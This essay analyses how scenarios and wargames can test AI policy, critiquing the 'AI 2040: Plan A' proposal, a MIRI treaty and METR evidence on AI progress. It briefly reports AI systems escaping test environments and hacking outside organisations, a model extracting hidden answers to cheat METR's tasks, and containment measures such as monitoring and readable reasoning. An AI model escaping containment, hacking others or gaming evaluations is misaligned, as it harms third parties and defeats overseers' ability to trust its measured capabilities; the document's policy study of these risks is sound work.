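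Recent events make liability look somewhat better than it does in the example. In a Lawfare podcast of August 2026, the host, Kevin Frazier, said that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and hacked outside organisations. So unreleased systems can injure people who are able to sue, long before any catastrophe. A liability law might make developers more careful with such systems for a year or two before a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*, even if it did nothing once the crisis came. The writer will see this benefit only if the story starts on the day the law takes effect rather than in October 2027.

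### Costs and objections

The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have four drawbacks, including distracting detail and length. Readers get caught up in details because a story has to pick one path and cannot easily include a sentence like "then, with 38 per cent probability, the government nationalises the company". They can't tell which details the writer is sure of, or which ones matter to the argument. Footnotes and supplements help, but they make the scenario longer. *AI 2027* runs to about 50 pages, and an official with ten minutes also needs a list of the main points. The group thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

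The third drawback is false confidence. Writers who have filled in many details may feel surer of the whole scenario while still being confused about the parts they covered only briefly. Outside reviewers are the best protection. The fourth drawback, which the group thinks may be the most serious, is that writers can become attached to their scenario and forget that even their best guess may be unlikely, especially since people tend to rate events they can easily imagine as more probable. To counter this, the group suggests writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and preferring policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

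A commenter on the post made a different objection, arguing that states do not follow their incentives consistently and citing President Trump's tariffs and incoherent export controls, which seemed to owe more to ego or whim than to national interest. A reply in the AI Futures Project discussion defended the question as a sanity check, without claiming that the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when a major actor goes against its incentives, that counts against the plan, but the plan can survive if its author gives a good argument that the actor will do so.

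This is a fair answer for plans that depend on somebody being irrational, but it helps less with plans that assume everybody will be sensible, which is probably the more common mistake. A treaty may serve both sides' interests and still collapse because one leader feels insulted. A writer can check for this assumption by rerunning the scenario with one important actor doing something foolish at the worst moment.

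Another reader observed that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who obeys without being forced. It helps to write a name or an office beside each decision. In the story about the reporting rule, no one could have been named beside the decision to delay the release.

A proposal passes this test if its supporters can write a plausible scenario in which it helps. Passing doesn't show how likely that scenario is or what the proposal would do in others. Suppose a policy does 10 units of good in a scenario with a 15 per cent chance and 2 units of harm in all the rest. Its supporters can write an honest and convincing story about it, yet on average it does 0.2 units of net harm (0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 2 = −0.2). The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimate that a building firm submits with its bid. A client would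 be foolish to consider a firm without them, but wouldn't hire a firm just because it had them.

If the supporters cannot write such a story, the group considers it a serious warning sign. That seems right, though the cause may be a lack of imagination or a scenario so harsh that no policy would succeed in it. The same test should apply to the alternatives. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who expect society to muddle through should also have to describe what that would look like.

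### Giving the other parts to other people

A writer working alone chooses every actor's moves, and can easily give opponents only the ones that the plan can handle. In a role-play exercise, other people choose the opponents' moves. The AI Futures Project values its own exercises because each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role, which makes the resulting stories roughly in equilibrium.

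The same game can also be played many times. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. Races to build AI repeatedly destabilised the world of the game, and the interests of companies and nations were hard to align. A pattern that recurs with different players is less likely to be one person's quirk, though it may still result partly from the rules of the game.

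RAND has built a series of such exercises, called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with players including policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours and need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group discusses what to recommend to the President. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's, and develops over two turns.

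RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes what the players faced. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had passed a threshold it considered to be AGI and asked for direct government support.

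The players first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind China's deadline and the company's announcement, and they wanted a government that could check those claims. They also argued about what was holding American companies back, and often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

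The players' advice depended heavily on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

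People who had read the same briefing could recommend nearly opposite policies because they disagreed about the time available and the value of being first. Someone testing a proposal this way should ask the players for their estimates of both before asking for advice. A treaty that takes two years to negotiate will look hopeless to a player who thinks the government has three months, whatever its other merits. Running the exercise twice, with the time fixed at a few months in one session and several years in the other, may be better still.

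In other RAND scenarios, different assumptions divided the players. In Robot Insurgency, which opens with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, Smith and colleagues found that the players' response depended on who was responsible. The players saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for an assertive response, but if an AI beyond anyone's control was responsible, they wanted China's help at once. They did not think the government could do both. They did find some steps worth taking in either case, such as building stronger defences for critical infrastructure.

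The choice of crisis therefore needs to suit the proposal. A liability law aimed at misuse would be tested more fairly in Viral Uplift, a scenario about AI-generated viruses. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran this scenario ten times with 119 participants. Retraining schemes are better tested in the economic scenarios. In nearly all of the 26 games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social disruption, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining programmes could respond. This warning is informed opinion about an imagined crisis, not a measurement, but a defender of retraining would have to answer it first.

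RAND's format is seriously limited as a test of a proposal. Its designers write both turns in advance and the players all advise the same President, so nobody tries to defeat the plan on behalf of Beijing or the company. The exercise brings out what advisers assume, but the designers still decide what happens next. Three people might be able to test the reporting rule in an afternoon. One would play the agency, another the minister, and the third a developer instructed to put its model to use as fast as the law allows.

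## Worked example: the assumptions behind a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a far larger proposal than the reporting rule. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario with more than a dozen supplements. The announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expects most people to reduce it to a few sentences, chiefly that the world should slow AI down and that this requires a deal with China. That summary would leave out the other conditions the plan depends on.

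### The plan

Plan A begins in much the same world as *AI 2027*. AI research is about to speed itself up so fast that nobody can control the result (an "intelligence explosion"), and superintelligence would arrive in 2030. But in Plan A, the American government makes only good choices, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the scenario's central deal. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. According to the group's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, compute-intensive AI research stops for about six months in 2029. Training then resumes under a cap on AI capabilities, which the two countries raise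 together.

From about 2030, most improvement comes from adding compute, because the deal holds back new algorithms. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calls this a pause in software progress, though the plan's supplement describes a limit on the rate of progress. Companies publish nearly all their research, including code, but the finished models stay locked in the data centres. In the mid-2030s the countries pause again, once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, AI systems get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

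To deter cheating, each country puts its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them. The American ones go to Mongolia and the Chinese ones to Canada. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

The group published a supplement on its assumptions, partly to separate its predictions from its recommendations. The table lists the seven assumptions that matter most. The judgements about which ones the plan depends on are based on the premise that the goal is a safe route to superintelligence.

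| Assumption | What the authors offer in support | Load-bearing? | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is otherwise near | Their models of AI progress, in which it arrives in 2030 without a deal | Yes | Governments pay for a very intrusive system to prevent something that was not about to happen |
| Progress needs large amounts of compute | Breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leading companies use have been rare | Yes | Small hidden groups can build dangerous AI while inspectors watch the wrong buildings |
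| Governments can find and declare nearly all compute | Few firms design or make the chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records reveal most of the rest | Yes, though the exact percentage is not | A hidden project may reach superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment |
| Inspection technology is ready in time | An estimate of one to two years' work | Partly | Countries can verify a complete stop, but not limited training |
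| Both governments prefer the deal | China is behind and gains from a tie, and Washington fears losing control | Yes | The race continues |
| Alignment research uses the delay well | Expert-level AI does the research in secure data centres, and outsiders can check it | Yes | The delay ends and nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe |
| The deal lasts until about 2040 | Some arms treaties have lasted decades, and each side can destroy the other's compute | Yes | The race restarts with far more compute |

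### Whether superintelligence is near

The rest of the plan has little purpose without the first assumption. The authors have recently become more confident in it. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace all of a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. How well the evidence supports such dates is a separate question.

Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, objects mainly to the economics. Plan A projects growth so fast that every American could receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Krier does not believe real GDP will grow by 50 per cent in 2032. He thinks the plan's model moves much too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and fitted into organisations, and then to robots and factories that reproduce themselves. He compares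 the plan to a highly leveraged bet because it recommends very disruptive measures on the basis of many disputed assumptions. He also doubts that superintelligence has to arrive as a single entity with drives of its own.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that its authors have argued for explosive growth at length and that Krier does not engage with their reasons. It also says that the scenario contains many AI systems with many different goals. In the comments, one author says that the central disagreement is whether AI much smarter than humans is real, and that the plan's policies make sense only if it is.

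That is an unusually frank statement of an assumption the plan depends on, but it probably combines two assumptions. One commenter replied that people can expect superintelligence without expecting fast adoption or explosive growth. The deal requires only the first belief, since a hidden superintelligence could be just as dangerous in a year when GDP grew by 3 per cent. Other parts of the plan do depend on growth. It pays for the dividend, and Astral Codex Ten's case for the plan relies on a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, including people who would otherwise resist a slowdown. If Krier is right about robots and wrong about superintelligence, there is still a reason to make a deal, but it becomes much harder to win support for one.

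### Finding the chips and watching them

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI cannot do without it and will probably need more. A new design that needs far less compute could undermine this. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader suggested that a hidden project might develop a brain-like system. The reply was that such large jumps have been rare, and that somebody would have to explain why Plan A would make them more common.

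There are two estimates of how much compute governments could find. Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres a government could declare. The figures measure slightly different things and are compatible.

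The missing 1.5 per cent is easier to judge as a number of chips, usually counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Plan A puts the world total at about 200 million at the start of 2029. Forethought gives China's share before the deal as 8 per cent, which would be 16 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is 240,000. In one branch of the scenario, Plan A gives a covert project about 500,000, which is roughly twice the concealment its headline figure implies but only a four-hundredth of the world total.

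The AI Futures Project calculates that a project of this size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The organisation estimates a chance of under 10 per cent that the project would both stay hidden and move fast enough, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, since slowing America down would be a gain in itself. This is a fair point about motives, but that gain is mostly a reason for China to sign. Cheating adds to it only if the hidden project has some chance of success and the penalty for discovery is small.

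The estimate also depends on how many new algorithms reach the hidden project, and the plan's call for companies to publish nearly everything conflicts with its aim of limiting that project. The plan's very rough guess is that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under that policy, 47 per cent if auditors released only edited reports, and 14 per cent if researchers had to live inside the secure sites. It still recommends publication, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects and that outside experts would be expected to catch regulators' mistakes. Its main protection against leaks is to have fewer new algorithms to leak. If that looked too risky, a government could choose the edited reports and keep the rest of the plan, which one author confirms does not depend on full publication.

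*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if they had access to the buildings. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, in principle with off-the-shelf parts, if guards and inspectors can make sure it is wired correctly. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more pessimistic about mobile devices such as weapons, but Plan A doesn't need to inspect those.

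A delay in the verification technology would not by itself end the deal. Supervised training requires each side to see inside the other's computers, but chip counts and physical inspections could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research. If the technology took five years instead of two, the countries could therefore extend the complete stop of 2029, as long as the deal lasted. The authors accept that slow progress on verification would make their plan riskier, more frantic and more expensive, but they still prefer it to the alternatives.

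The monitoring threatens privacy even if it works. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that if most of the economy comes to run on AI, a government that can read what goes through the data centres can read almost anything. The plan limits consumer AI with a firm guarantee that nobody keeps records to about 100,000 H100s' worth of compute worldwide. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules with those for controlled medicines, whose makers and buyers have to register and accept inspections. The comparison fits the tracking of chips, but it does not address the worry that governments could read what people type into AI systems.

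### Why two governments would sign

The plan assumes that China will want a deal because it is losing. The more capable AI becomes, the more dangerous it is to be behind, and an enforced tie would be better than defeat. The same critical essay gives reasons to doubt this. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists the fields in which China leads, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and rare earths. A rising and confident country may not believe that a few months' gap in one technology threatens its future, even if it does.

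One author conceded that this would undermine China's motive for a deal. He added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one, since the side that is falling behind wants a deal more. This is reasonable, but the United States has to be worried enough to give up a lead at the same time as China is worried enough to accept foreign inspectors, and both conditions may hold only briefly.

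The assumption that the United States would sign is the weaker part of the case, because the scenario simply stipulates it. Scenario writers are supposed to check whether each actor would really behave as described, but Plan A doesn't do this for the United States, the most important actor. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that the scenario's authors expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies but do not explore what would happen if it succeeded. A reader of the announcement listed further political assumptions. American leaders would have to see AI and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028, and then leave the companies in private hands even though a government takeover might be more popular. *Additional research for Plan A* says the authors are especially uncertain about how America would govern itself during the plan.

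Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. He argues that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy requires. He is right that such a scenario cannot test the politics, but the assumption is still useful for working out what a willing government should do and whether China could defeat the plan by cheating.

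The plan also lacks a procedure for settling disputes after the treaty is signed. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. The critical essay objects that treaties normally replace such confrontations with agreed procedures, and that without them each country's only formal remedy is to destroy the other's data centres and lose its own. It suggests that the omission is deliberate, because a procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing. If the two countries have equal votes, they can deadlock, and neither is likely to let other countries break the tie.

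The author who replied said that the group had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better suggestion, and thought even this loose arrangement was an improvement on today's. That may be so, but governments deciding whether to sign would compare it with their other options. Under the deal, they would exchange a diffuse and uncertain danger from AI for the definite danger that a rival could cripple much of their economy in a day. Smaller penalties, such as shutting one data centre for a month, would make the exchange more attractive. Somebody could add the missing procedure, but a government that does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to negotiate such a procedure.

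### What the delay is for

A delay helps only if someone uses it to make superintelligence safe. The plan relies on AI systems to do most of this work, without assuming they are trustworthy. Guards search people for storage devices, data connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers also keep the systems' written reasoning readable. The plan does not rely on these measures to contain a superintelligence, so it pauses AI development at the level of the best human experts.

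Krier argues that people learn about a technology by developing it, and that they would know less now if development had paused at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. The authors agree, and give this as their reason for continuing to build more capable systems before the long pause. They also expect publication to help, because academics and rival companies could run experiments on the newest models.

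The short summary makes a more troublesome criticism, that companies lose much of their reason to make discoveries if they have to share every one. The plan presents this as a benefit for algorithms that make AI more capable. It gives less detail on who will pay for safety research, although the plan fails unless that research succeeds. Governments could fund the research directly from data centre permit fees, but they would have to plan for that from the start.

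### What a late breakdown would cost

The paper is sympathetic to Plan S, its name for stopping AI research altogether, but says even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within about a decade. The precedents it cites are the START nuclear treaties, which lasted some thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two. The paper therefore recommends using the available time as productively as possible, which means letting compute grow.

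Davidson's objection is that this growth makes a later breakdown more dangerous. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at the gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood inside to study it. His figures start from the authors' own growth rates, which they give in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. By the start of 2033 that makes

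3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100 times.

One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add another 1.9 orders of magnitude, so by 2040 the total is about 10,000 times. By the paper's estimate, ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion following a breakdown in 2033 would then be 5² = 25 times faster, and one following a breakdown in 2040 would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

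The arithmetic is right, but the second figure is uncertain. The speed-up in 2040 is about 240 times at the low end of the paper's range for the later years and about 1,600 times at the high end. All of these figures also depend on extending the fivefold rule far beyond anything anyone has observed. The conclusion still holds, since even a speed-up of 25 times would leave governments almost no time to react.

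How much this matters depends on when the deal is likely to fail. Friedman reports the authors' estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, at about 6 per cent, the chance of failure would be 18 per cent in the first three years and a further 30 per cent in the following seven. If the deal did fail in that decade, it would therefore probably be after compute had grown a hundredfold.

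The plan's answer to this problem, which Davidson raised when he commented on a draft, is mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson sees three difficulties with it. The victim has to detect cheating very quickly (several days could be too slow), destroy the data centres before the cheat can defend them, and be willing to go through with it. He worries most about willingness, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres loses its own, along with the chip factories and robots that could rebuild them, which by then make up much of the economy.

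China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Davidson reports that by 2040 the plan gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent. The chips each country stores out of the other's reach follow the older split of 80 to 8. If the other chips were destroyed, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. In a comment below the critical essay, its author adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of an AI breakout might be the judgment of experts who often disagree.

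In the assumptions supplement, co-author Thomas Larsen accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if rapid growth has large benefits, verification is reliable and the threat of destruction is reliable. These are three more load-bearing assumptions, all vulnerable, and they support one component of the plan.

Whether the component is worth its risk also depends on how dangerous the world would be without any deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the deal holds and that the deal has a 48 per cent chance of failing. Someone who thinks catastrophe 99 per cent likely without a deal loses almost nothing if the deal fails, because things could hardly get worse. Even if failure meant certain disaster, the overall risk would be

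0.52 × 0.05 + 0.48 × 1 ≈ 0.51

or about half of what it was. Someone who starts from 10 per cent, and thinks a late breakdown would raise that to 40 per cent, gets

0.52 × 0.05 + 0.48 × 0.40 ≈ 0.22

so for this person the plan more than doubles the danger. Davidson makes the same point without the sums, and he still finds the basic logic of Plan A sound.

He leans towards the opposite order, in which countries would first freeze the construction of chips and factories and let software improve slowly. This might make the AI systems harder to understand, and new algorithms would be more likely to leak. But a government could add data centres later if it changed its mind, whereas tearing down existing ones would be very hard. This order seems the better starting point while nobody knows whether the threat of destruction would work.

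### The MIRI treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for postponing superintelligence until people can develop it safely, potentially for decades. The paper includes a draft treaty and a series of stages leading up to it. It also states the beliefs that distinguish its plan from others, so a reader who rejects one of them can see where they disagree.

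In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Violators would face penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of their infrastructure. Scher acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

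The treaty and Plan A share the first five assumptions in the table: superintelligence is close enough to justify the restrictions, compute is essential, chips can be traced, inspection works and rival governments will agree. Evidence against any of these would weaken both proposals, so their chances of success are not independent. The treaty requires somewhat less of inspection technology, because a ban on large training runs is easier to check than a limit on them. But research inspectors would have a harder job under the treaty, because they would have to find forbidden ideas as well as hardware.

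The proposals differ on the last two assumptions. The AI Futures Project offers a fair test for choosing between its Plan A and a full stop. A government should prefer the stop if it expects the deal to be stable and thinks more capable AI would add little to safety research or be too dangerous to build. It should prefer Plan A if the deal looks fragile and more capable AI would be both safe and useful. A treaty to stop for decades would have to survive many changes of government. If it ran the same 6 per cent yearly risk of collapse as Plan A, it would have only about a 27 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. If it did fail, though, it would probably leave behind less computing power for a rapid advance in AI, since a ban on large training runs removes much of the reason to build enormous data centres.

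### If progress is slow

The short summary notes that the authors say little about slower progress. Astral Codex Ten concedes that if AI is heading only for some impressive inventions in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". One of its readers disagreed, because slowing AI down would then delay those inventions for no benefit. Both could be right, because in the scenario the government acts only after several alarming events, and if these never happen it may never adopt the plan. The harm the reader describes would come from adopting it because of the forecast alone.

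Some parts of the plan would keep most of their value. Research on inspection technology is cheap compared with the rest of the plan, and any later agreement about AI could use it. The low-regret recommendations in Noahpinion cover seven areas. One is verification, and another is the government's own ability to understand AI, which Plan A also requires. Giving outside researchers access to the newest models would help people find ordinary faults in them, however fast AI progresses.

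If AI progress is slow, a register of large chip purchases would be worth less, but it would cost little and would help a government enforce export controls. A limit on AI capabilities would do no harm if officials set it at the level at which systems become dangerous, because no system would reach it. The restrictions on new algorithms, however, would apply no matter how weak the systems were. Compulsory publication would also become a drawback, because it is meant to weaken companies' incentive to find better algorithms, and in a slow world those algorithms would mostly mean cheaper and more useful products.

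The deal itself would lose value if the countries signed it too early, because treaties weaken over time. The authors estimate that one signed ten years too soon would have only about an even chance of being intact when the danger arrived. The data centres in Mongolia and Canada would be the worst thing to have built too early. Both countries would have exposed a valuable industry to attack by a rival, and it would stay exposed until superintelligence appeared.

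## Checking the technical and economic assumptions against evidence

Plan A assumes that AI will keep improving quickly and that progress needs large amounts of compute. Many smaller proposals share those assumptions, and often also assume that AI can speed up its own development, that rivals cannot easily copy the leading developers, and that economic effects will arrive soon. Researchers have measured something relevant to each of these five assumptions, but seldom exactly what a policy depends on.

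### The pace of improvement

Emergency laws and crash programmes make sense only if AI keeps improving quickly. The best-known evidence on this comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to an AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure called the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can work alone for eight hours or do everything a person does in a working day.

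A model that fails half the time is not very reliable. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. A model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would then complete two-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

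The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, with a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of period matters because, over two years, horizons grow 13-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 290-fold at the fastest. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Two years later, the horizon would be about 70 hours (less than two working weeks) at the slowest rate and about 1,570 hours (nine months of full-time work) at the fastest.

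The tests cause much of the uncertainty. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes for the same model. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

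Cheating adds to the problem. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes extracted hidden answers instead of solving the task. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

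The newest results, from 20 November, come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When models were asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

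OpenAI has begun to publish figures from its own research. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) succeeded on 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures, with the middle of each band as the task length, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's trends. It is still far shorter than the horizon on METR's own tasks.

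The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This result is rough because it extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, but it fits Naam's main complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Which horizon to use depends on the policy. Someone worried about an AI that succeeds once at something dangerous should look at the 50 per cent horizon or an even lower success rate, while someone planning for AI to replace staff should look at 80 per cent or higher.

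Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from METR's measure because the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. OpenAI's figures partly address the objection about unrealistic tasks, since they come from real work and show rapid improvement. It is less clear that the pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

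### Research that speeds itself up

Rules about how companies use their models in-house matter much more if those models are helping to build their successors. The best evidence comes from an investigation that METR published on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by an index that combines many test scores. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall estimate is about 2, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the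 cause.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. On average, those using its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Even an accurate answer would not describe the whole company. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, as slow as before. The whole then goes only

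1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast.

Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

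The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the reading of the test scores, which are among the evidence that remains. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he points out that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he puts the speed-up at about 1.4. The researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic left in. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the missing material. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast, and that the index covers only work that is easy to check.

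Evidence from elsewhere is more modest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents were better value only up to a budget limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model, and the best agent improved the record by about 1.5 per cent. However, METR tested public models on a task that people had already optimised heavily, whereas Anthropic's researchers use stronger, unreleased models across all their work.

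Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it had not reached that threshold. Within three months, 80,000 Hours reports, it said in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it had, based partly on what it expects from its next models. Policy advice that relies on the August statement is therefore out of date.

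Even a doubling of research speed is different from research that keeps speeding itself up. If research runs at twice its old speed, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. If instead every year's worth of progress doubles the speed, the first takes 12 months, the second six and the third three, and the total stays under 24 months however many follow. METR's finding is evidence of a speed-up, but not yet of this second pattern. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. In July 2025, Newman, Khan and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, recorded a similar split at an expert workshop, where some observers expected fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as one more software tool.

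Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's finding of a multiplier of 2 in October several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's multiplier covers all progress, including progress from extra compute, while the scenario's covers only algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress and the other half has kept its old pace, algorithmic progress must have tripled for the total to double (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 only in January 2027. Comparing the two multipliers directly, without this adjustment, would make METR's 2 in October look slightly late.

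### Whether training compute tracks capability

Export controls on chips, the reporting rule's threshold and both international agreements all assume that compute is a guide to capability, but they rely on different versions of that assumption. Export controls work only if the best models require more compute than a rival can get. For a fixed threshold to work, a given level of danger must also keep requiring about the same amount of compute.

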